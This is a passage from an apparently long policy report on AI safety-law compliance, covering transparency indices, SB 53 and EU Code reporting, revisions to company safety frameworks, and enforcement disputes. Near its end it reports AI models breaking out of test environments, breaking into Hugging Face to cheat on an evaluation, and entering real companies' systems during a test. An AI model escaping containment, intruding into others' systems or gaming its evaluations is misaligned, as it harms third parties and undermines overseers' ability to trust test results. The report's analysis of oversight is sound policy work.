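Much of that decline may come from changes to the Index. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, often making them stricter, and they scored several companies for the first time. They also found some real reversals. For example, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training. Comparisons between companies within the 2025 edition are more reliable than the trend between editions.

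The entries on risk are the most relevant to model evaluation:

- Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Twelve of the 13 published results on what their models could do well.
- Five companies named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. Google, Meta and xAI did not.
- Only IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat a risk evaluation.

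Wan and colleagues point out that a good capability score helps sell a model, while a bad risk result may help someone sue the company. Companies that had signed the EU Code scored slightly higher than the others, but mostly on matters such as usage policies, so this is weak evidence that the Code had already improved reporting on dangerous capabilities. Most of the information also dates from before the EU duties began, because the companies and researchers prepared their reports in May and June 2025.

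Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists the December 2025 edition as current, so the Index has no scores yet for the period since SB 53 took effect.

A company's transparency score can vary widely depending on what is measured. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) scored the documentation of 50 models and put xAI among the leading companies, at about 80 per cent compliance. The Transparency Index had given xAI 14 out of 100. The two studies covered different Grok models and also used different criteria. Mamirov and colleagues gave safety evaluation and critical risk 45 per cent of the weight, whereas about a third of the Index concerns data, computing power and other resources, on which xAI disclosed almost nothing. Mamirov and colleagues also found 947 different section names in the documents, with information on usage alone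 under 97 different labels. A regulator comparing two companies' reports would first have to work out which sections cover the same subject.

### What SB 53 adds to a voluntary report

California's legislators justified their law much as New York's did. They found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", a passage of the statute reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach behind the law, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims.

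For a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, the required report resembles the system card it was already publishing. The main change is that the company now risks a penalty if it skips the report or publishes it months late.

The statute should therefore have had its largest effect on companies that had disclosed little. Meta and xAI fit that prediction. By the Index's standard, neither published risk results for its flagship at release in spring 2025, and both reported catastrophic-risk tests for their 2026 models. Meta also named its outside evaluators when the Future of Life Institute asked. The timing fits less well for xAI, which published a card with some risk results for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, before SB 53 applied. By then, xAI already had to report to the AI Office because it had signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta had not signed but still had to comply with Article 55, so SB 53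 may not fully explain its change either.

Google's reporting became less detailed in early 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had a model card and a full safety report. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first of its Pro models released under SB 53, Google published a card with a short paragraph of results for each risk. Ten sections of that card, including the one on risks and mitigations, only refer readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. At least two months later, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card also mentions no outside evaluators, although Google told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had tested the model for all four of the Code's risks.

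This format is partly justified, since an unchanged description of the hardware doesn't need repeating. But readers still have to guess which parts of the older safety report apply to a model with noticeably different abilities. Google also left in a footnote about the table in its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite card.

### Longer reports and more informative ones

A report becomes more informative when it helps readers judge whether the developer's conclusion follows from its tests, which extra pages may not do. In the Gemini 3 Pro card, Google DeepMind wrote that it was including more essential information than before and mentioned training data, distribution and intended uses. These additions help businesses that build on the model, but readers need the separate safety report to judge whether the model could assist with a cyberattack.

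Reed and colleagues compared what the three detailed reports of spring 2025 disclosed about biological and chemical tests with the STREAM reporting standard. They found that the amount of information varied greatly, even within one report. OpenAI's o3 report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a test with longer questions about biological risk. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23.

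A report combining the best parts of all three would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each company could have improved its report by adopting practices from the other two. No report met the remaining seven criteria, and none included a sample question, for example. Anthropic reported results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required simple facts or a difficult plan.

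None of the three companies stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Without such a statement, a developer can decide that a score is acceptable after seeing it. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card has a similar weakness, because Google reports the model's RE-Bench score without a figure for the alert threshold, as it does for the manipulation tests.

OpenAI's recent system cards contain far more detail but omit a risk rating that its own framework promises. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI said it would assign each new model risk tiers, including one for loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has published no such tier for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI assessed both models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.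 The Astra card therefore includes many results on whether the model misbehaves, but no overall rating of the risk that people could lose control of it. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53.

A developer that publishes on time may also publish before the text is ready. OpenAI released the Astra card with the model on 3 September 2026 and revised the section on alignment six days later. The revision clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training, and how the test with a planted target related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. It also expanded the warning about the limits of these results. These points affect how far readers can rely on the results, and the earliest readers did not have them in full. OpenAI published a log of the changes, so later readers can see what it revised.

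### Two other disclosure duties

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the AI Office. These summaries show how companies respond when the law requires them to publish something they would rather keep private, although they contain no safety tests. The Transparency Index found that training data was among the subjects companies were most secretive about, so the appearance of these summaries is fairly good evidence that the law caused them.

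AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted the public summaries in August, just after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The Lab found 39 and judged that another 20 were missing, so about two-thirds of the expected summaries existed. Of the 38 it graded, most received a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness.

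Many summaries were hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, not with its model documentation. Several companies said they had used Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, but not which version, and no company listed the websites it had crawled itself. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab acknowledged that OpenAI might not need a second summary if Sol was built on Luna. As in the Deep Think dispute, how many reports a company must publish depends on what counts as a separate model.

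If companies answer a template's specific questions this vaguely, SB 53's looser requirement for "summaries" of risk assessments is unlikely to produce detailed reports by itself.

The much larger group of people who share models online rarely mention the AI Act in their public documentation. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched about 4.2 million descriptions of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face and found that only 1,394, or 0.033 per cent, explicitly referred to the Act. Of these, 1,129 were statements about compliance or responsibility, often a few sentences in which the owner claimed to comply or said that users were responsible for complying. They seldom explained how anyone had complied.

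That tiny percentage is weak evidence about frontier developers, because most of the items are small projects or datasets with no duty to assess systemic risk, and an owner can comply without mentioning the Act. The researchers found a few changes in conduct. In one discussion, the owners of the image models Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had withdrawn both models partly to prepare for the Act's requirements. The more relevant finding for model reports is that an author can easily add a sentence about compliance without adding any evidence for it.

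### Models used inside the company

Public reports reveal the least about models that developers use internally. In its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, Partnership on AI warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct information to private channels. Developers send the full Model Report to the AI Office and the summaries of risks from internal use to California's emergency services office.

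Even these regulators may learn little about internal use. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California receives summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. This is hard to reconcile with the "verify" half of the approach that Ziosi and colleagues describe, and they also say that California needs more capacity for evaluation and assessment. In Europe, developers must describe their internal use of a model in the Model Report, but the report is due only when the model reaches the market. Before then, the main document available to the AI Office is the developer's general safety framework.

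A model used inside the company may have fewer safeguards than the one customers receive, and it may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Staff can also modify it continually, whereas a public release has a date and a version number that can trigger a new report. Customers, journalists and outside researchers often notice problems with a public model, but nobody outside the company can do this for an internal one.

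Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what developers should disclose about such models. They propose questions in four areas:

- Capabilities: how the internal model is related to the public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research ability, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models it uses.
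- Usage: which tasks it performs, whether it works without human direction for minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safeguards: how the company monitors the model, and whether anyone has tried to get it to fool the monitors.
- Governance: who has access, which uses the company forbids, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

Their proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, even if the public can use it too. Kwon and Casper count only systems available exclusively within the company. The broader definition seems more useful, because a model that is harmless as a public chatbot may be dangerous once it can rewrite the code used to train its successor.

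Developers have some good reasons to keep this information private. Publishing it could reveal a research strategy to competitors or help an attacker evade the monitoring. News that a company had shifted most of its computing power to internal models might push its rivals to do the same. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing only general or delayed summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or auditors. They suggest reporting test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that no format can protect a company from embarrassment if a regulator dislikes what it finds.

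Developers already disclose some of this voluntarily. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its Codex coding model to debug Codex's own training. Anthropic reported that staff using its Mythos Preview model estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity. Such statements suggest how useful the models are, which companies have a commercial reason to publicize. The share of training changes that a human expert reviews would be a better indicator of the danger, but neither SB 53 nor the Code requires developers to publish it.

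## How safety frameworks changed once the law required them

Because SB 53 holds a large developer to its own safety framework, a company that promises little there has little to comply with.

### The frameworks in 2025

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, most after promising it at the Seoul summit of 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve on nine elements. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine defined capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven committed to drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta covered all nine elements. xAI covered six, leaving out conditions for halting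 development, a commitment to draw out full capabilities and a timetable for evaluations.

METR recorded only whether each framework contained an element. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve companies on how firm and detailed their promises were. It gave each company a score from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34 per cent overall, OpenAI 33, Meta 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. The median was 18.

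Low scores were to be expected because the benchmark was deliberately demanding and the industry was young. The gap between companies is more informative. A company that had copied the best-scoring practice already in use for each criterion would have reached 54 per cent, three times the median.

The companies lost many points for discretionary wording. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10 per cent on a process for finding new kinds of risk. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues graded only what the companies had written, so a company with good practices would have scored badly if its document gave little detail about them.

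Most frameworks were therefore already vague before developers could be fined for breaking them, so a vague framework in 2026 is only weak evidence that the law caused the vagueness.

### Two companies write a second framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major developer to publish such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Both companies kept their older frameworks as voluntary policies. The two new frameworks are the easiest written changes to attribute to the law, because each company wrote its new framework expressly to meet legal duties.

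Anthropic explained that the new document would address SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to describe what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. OpenAI (2026) similarly explained that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation, including for practices that go beyond legal requirements, and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific duties.

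| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Written for SB 53 and other rules | Voluntary | Written for SB 53 and the EU Code |
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage; automated AI research | Cyber; chemical to nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control; manipulation since March 2026 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber; AI self-improvement | Cyber; chemical to nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation |
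| Thresholds | Capability thresholds | Risk tiers | High and Critical | Three tiers per risk, except manipulation |
| Evaluations | Overall Risk Report every three to six months | Capabilities assessed against the tiers | Tests designed to detect High and Critical capability | Tests before deployment; outside evaluators optional |
| Consequences | Keep existing safeguards; delay only with a clear lead | No binding safeguards attached to tiers, according to Gallagher | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | No deployment while risk exceeds "acceptable levels" |

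#### Thresholds

Both legal documents sort risks into what the Code calls "tiers". The Code, as METR quotes it, requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. SB 53 requires only that a developer describe how it sets thresholds.

OpenAI met the requirement for biological and chemical weapons largely by relabelling its existing risk levels. Tier 2 repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of High almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats the definition of Critical. Deciding whether a model gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" still takes judgment under either label. In September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. If Critical corresponds to Tier 3 for cybersecurity too, Astra has reached the highest tier, and OpenAI would have to define another to satisfy the Code.

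The laws had a clearer effect on which risks the documents cover. OpenAI's legal document covers loss of control, while its Preparedness Framework tracks only one part of that risk, AI self-improvement. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from version 3.0 of its voluntary policy, but its Frontier Compliance Framework includes all three. In March 2026, Anthropic also added "nascent risk tiers for Harmful Manipulation" to that framework, according to a changelog reproduced in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Only the Code requires developers to cover manipulation, so it very probably prompted the addition.

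#### Evaluations

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to test models before deployment and compare the results with performance levels set in advance. It then reaches a "holistic judgment" on whether a model has crossed a threshold. It "may" ask outside experts, including independent evaluators, for help. This is weaker than the Code, which requires outside testing unless an exemption applies.

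The difference may be smaller in the version the AI Office receives, because in Europe the public document is only a summary. METR (2025) drafted an example framework, based mainly on the Code, with a section estimating when the developer will reach higher tiers. OpenAI publishes no such estimates. In California, however, the public document is the framework itself, so the state's attorney general cannot enforce, as a framework promise, anything that appears only in the European filing.

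OpenAI also limits the document mainly to models it has deployed externally. It covers internal use "in some cases", to address the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

#### Consequences

The two OpenAI documents differ most in the safeguards they require at each risk level. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches High must have robust safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Frontier Governance Framework instead has a general rule that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it does not require any particular safeguard when a model reaches Tier 2 or Tier 3.

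If OpenAI released a model at the High level without extra safeguards, the model's level alone would be enough to show that required safeguards were missing under the Preparedness Framework. A regulator relying on the legal document would first have to show that the remaining risk was unacceptable, by a standard that OpenAI wrote and applies itself.

### The criticism that the binding document is the weaker one

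The Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety promises, made this complaint about Anthropic first. Gallagher calls the Frontier Compliance Framework "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy were therefore unenforceable, and the framework that could be enforced left Anthropic wide discretion. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with the legal framework, because the company designed it to be easy to pass.

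The criticism is persuasive about consequences, and OpenAI's later document fits it well. It is less persuasive about coverage, since the legal documents include risks that the voluntary ones leave out. Gallagher reports the policy writer Dean Ball's counterargument that SB 53's lack of specific requirements may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. This argument supports letting companies write the rules, but it does not explain why the rules they can be fined for breaking should be vaguer than the ones they follow voluntarily.

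Anthropic also seems to change its voluntary policy first and then update its legal one to match. According to its changelog, the company revised a threshold for automated research in the Frontier Compliance Framework in July 2026 to match version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had made smaller wording changes for the same reason in June. SB 53 lets the company make such changes without anyone's permission, provided that it publishes any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days.

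A regulator might still be able to enforce some of the voluntary text. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together" describe its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details on how it makes deployment decisions. An attorney general could therefore argue that the appendix is part of the legal framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

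### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had earlier described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund interpret that commitment as an implied promise to pause. Version 3.0 no longer contains that promise.

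Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay development and deployment as needed to contain catastrophic risk. The promise applies if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic also moved protection against model theft by the most capable state attackers from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with one. A model reached the lower of the old thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model reaches the new threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

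In exchange, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones, and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals on which it will publicly grade itself. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances, which did not yet apply to any of Anthropic's models when the policy came out.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the old policy had put "enormous" pressure on the company to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, since admitting them could force a ruinous slowdown.

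Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change but became more positive. They accept that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. But they had doubted that it would ever pause, partly because an escape clause already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They prefer an open admission to a promise the company would not keep. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

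Anthropic had also begun weakening the promise before any of these laws applied. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet its safety standards. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced a central part of this commitment with a weaker one, to act "promptly to reduce interim risk". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of that version, objected that the testing schedule had been loosened in a similar way. It argued that Anthropic should commit to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months, instead of promising only to check "routinely" whether one was due.

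None of Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 concerns legal liability. SB 53 did not prevent the change, although Anthropic had praised the law in December for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon such commitments. The law did not stop Anthropic because the commitment to pause was in its voluntary policy, and California enforces a separate document. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy rests on trust because Anthropic can change its contents at any time.

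### How much of a revision companies disclose

Anthropic openly announced the end of its pause commitment, but companies change dozens of smaller promises in the same revisions. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks that could be found and compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions. The comparison covered 710 commitments, defined as any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only "may".

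Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what happens as a result. Zhu checked each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or announcement. A change was classed as announced if a reader of that account would learn of the change and its direction. It was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Zhu classed all other material changes as silent.

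With *M* for all material changes, *P* for those partly announced and *S* for those that were silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

- Strict rate = (*S* + *P*) ÷ *M*
- Lenient rate = *S* ÷ *M*

Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026 shows how the measure works. Zhu traced 61 commitments and found five material changes, of which four were weakenings and one was an addition. Anthropic had published a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit), so no change was silent and both rates were zero.

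Zhu then used only the changelog and the version history entry, without the redline. The changelog covered a change in how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports but not the direction of that change, so *P* = 1. Neither text covered a change to the comparison used to decide when an internal model needs a Risk Report, so *S* = 1. The strict rate is then (1 + 1) ÷ 5, or 40 per cent, and the lenient rate is 1 ÷ 5, or 20 per cent.

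| Revision | Later version | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | New commitments | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 47 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| xAI, first to second draft | February 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No account | No account |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 30 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| xAI, February to August | August 2025 | 34 | 17 | 7 | No account | No account |
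| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 17 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| xAI, August to December | December 2025 | 9 | 1 | 5 | No account | No account |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 56 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 11 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 6 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
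| xAI, December to June | June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | No account | No account |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 11 | 9 | 71% | 25% |

Developers published a summary of the changes with eight of the revisions. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes, of which 118 (30 per cent) were not announced and 134 were only partly announced. Counting the partly announced changes as silent brings the total to 252 (64 per cent). For example, Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", over the rate of 2020 to 2024. It dropped both the figure and the dates in version 3.0, and said in the announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI reduced its 2023 commitment to keep enabling external research and government access to a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and did not mention this in any of the 12 items in its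 changelog.

Across all 12 pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated them. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to about 48 per cent. In its 2026 revision, for example, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and stated this in its changelog, but it also added 57 commitments.

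On the strict reading, which requires a changelog to state the direction of a change, companies failed to disclose 70 per cent of weakened commitments and 52 per cent of strengthened ones. On the lenient reading, which requires only a mention of the general subject, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent, and suggests that the people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what is new.

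#### The AI coders

Claude models did much of the classification. One assisted with the first pass through all 710 commitments, repeated it three times, and later re-coded 249 disputed rows without seeing the earlier codes. Two other Claude models classified a sample of 50. Zhu, who had designed the rules and the hypothesis, settled the disagreements, and no other person coded the data independently.

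The models' codes closely matched the final codes on whether a change was material, but much less on whether the company had announced it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two additional models scored 0.59 and 0.60 on that second question, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

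The lenient rate also fell from 53 to 30 per cent during checking, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The strict rate therefore seems more reliable, but it depends on how the text is divided. It fell to 49 per cent when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, which is another reason to want human coders. Zhu has released the data and instructions so that others can try.

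#### Revisions after the duties began

Nine of the 12 pairs end after the EU duties began in August 2025, and six end after SB 53 took effect. None ends after 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, so the study cannot measure the effect of those powers.

Zhu compared revisions before and after 1 January 2026. The strict rate rose from 60 to 67 per cent, and the share of changed commitments that were weakened fell from 78 to 72 per cent. If Zhu's counts are split at 2 August 2025 instead, the strict rate rises from 56 to 68 per cent and the weakened share falls from 87 to 70 per cent. Disclosure did not improve under either split. But different companies revised their frameworks in each period, and only two revisions with an account came before August 2025, so these numbers cannot establish what effect the laws had.

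The comparison also includes documents that the laws do not directly govern. Of the changes since January 2026 that came with an account, more than a third are from Anthropic's move to version 3.0 of its policy, which Anthropic does not treat as its SB 53 framework. Zhu collected the two companies' separate legal documents but did not track changes in them.

SB 53 already requires a justification for revisions, and the Code requires a changelog stating how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either requirement with a general sentence, like those that left a third of changes only partly announced. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. A redline with the direction added would do this with little effort.

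### Whether liability encourages vaguer promises

When a company can be penalized for breaking its promises, its lawyers have a reason to remove the precise ones. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may create liability, but reply that frameworks are meant to hold companies accountable in this way.

Two revisions from 2026 look like what a cautious lawyer would advise. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its changelog says it adjusted the timing "to align with regulatory obligations", and twelve months is the Code's minimum, so the legal requirement apparently led Microsoft to weaken a voluntary promise. xAI had made deployment conditional on a model being dishonest less than half the time on MASK, the test of lying under pressure. In June 2026 it replaced that limit with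 unspecified "systemic risk acceptance criteria", language close to the Code's. An outsider could have checked a published score against the old limit. But Grok 4.1 had come within about a point of that limit, according to Gallagher, so xAI had a reason to drop it even without a law.

Other evidence counts against liability as the main cause. In April 2025, months before the first of these duties began, OpenAI materially changed 32 existing commitments, weakening, removing or moving 30 of them. Google DeepMind deleted its numerical threshold while SB 53 was still a bill. Anthropic made its largest retreat in a document it regards as voluntary. Competition and uncertainty about how to measure risk explain these changes at least as well as liability does.

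Once the law made their safety promises enforceable, Anthropic and OpenAI kept their most specific safeguards in voluntary documents and used more general language in the documents they wrote for the regulator. They most likely did this to limit their liability, but they may instead have wanted to keep the legal text short and stable.

A better test would compare how strongly each company commits itself on the same subject in its two frameworks, using the scale from "must" to "may" that Zhu applied. If the legal text were consistently weaker, and if companies outside SB 53's thresholds showed no similar change after January 2026, liability would be the best explanation. Comparing successive versions of the legal documents would also help. Anthropic has issued four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, but the first three were no longer on its portal when Zhu looked for them. Readers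 therefore can't check Anthropic's description of its changes against the old text.

New York's law, which requires companies to describe each topic "in detail", will provide another test in 2027. If companies respond with more specific thresholds and consequences, a duty to give detail can outweigh their fear of being held to what they write. If they write longer descriptions but keep the word "may", the fear is probably stronger.

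## Whether developers followed the rules and regulators enforced them

A binding framework constrains a company only if somebody can show that a release broke it. The Midas Project made the first public attempt about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, when it accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety rules by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the model in early February 2026 and rated it High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards to keep a model with high cyber risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI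 did not publish its separate Frontier Governance Framework until May, so the complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework, which is older and more specific.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the clause, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It interprets the clause as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company explained this in the system card it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, and said that the model had not shown such autonomy.

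OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the clause before the release, as SB 53 allows. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous. According to Gallagher, neither did Mowshowitz or the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler. Gallagher also found a tension within the system card. In the introduction, OpenAI says it is "activating associated safeguards", but on a later page it acknowledges that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

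Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the release depended on an assessment of long-range autonomy, which OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to make. It relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI was more cautious with GPT-6 Astra that summer, when it prepared for Critical cyber capability because it could not rule that level out. If it had treated autonomy the same way in February, GPT-5.3-Codex might have needed the safeguards under either reading.

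In February, the California attorney general's office, which alone can seek a penalty, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That reply leaves unclear whether the office dismissed the complaint, is still examining it or never took it up. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53, and later gave the same answer about the missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra.

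Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it when it likes. The complaint would be harder to make today because the Frontier Governance Framework is vaguer.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's rule left less room for interpretation, because it contained a number. In August 2025, xAI published the first full version of its framework, six months after the deadline it had accepted at the Seoul summit. Under this framework, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on the MASK test. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time.

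xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher thinks the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for a model that acts as an agent. xAI's argument also has an awkward consequence. If the company can exempt a model by describing its purpose differently, the limit constrains only the models that xAI decides it should.

SB 53 was not yet in force, so California could not penalise the release. The EU duties had begun a few weeks earlier and xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, but the Commission could not fine anyone for another year. Even then, it would first have had to show that a small coding model posed systemic risk.

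xAI's next relevant result was better. Grok 4.1 Thinking, from November 2025, scored 49 per cent, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.) That was still before SB 53 took effect, so the statute's penalties cannot explain the improvement directly. If Grok 4.20 also met the limit in April 2026, that would add little, since xAI had already managed it without the statute. In June 2026, xAI removed the number from its framework. The limit was therefore legally enforceable in California for about five months, and xAI's conduct in that time offers no clear sign that enforceability made a difference.

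### When the model is still under test

The rules in both of these disputes applied to a release. In July 2026, however, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. They were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). By its own account, OpenAI had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation run (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

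*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google had an incident similar to Anthropic's. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

A duty that begins at release works well for risks that start when customers get access, such as a customer asking a model for help with a weapon. But a model that can attack other organisations during a test may do harm before release, when the developer does not yet have to produce a system card or a Model Report.

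#### The European dispute

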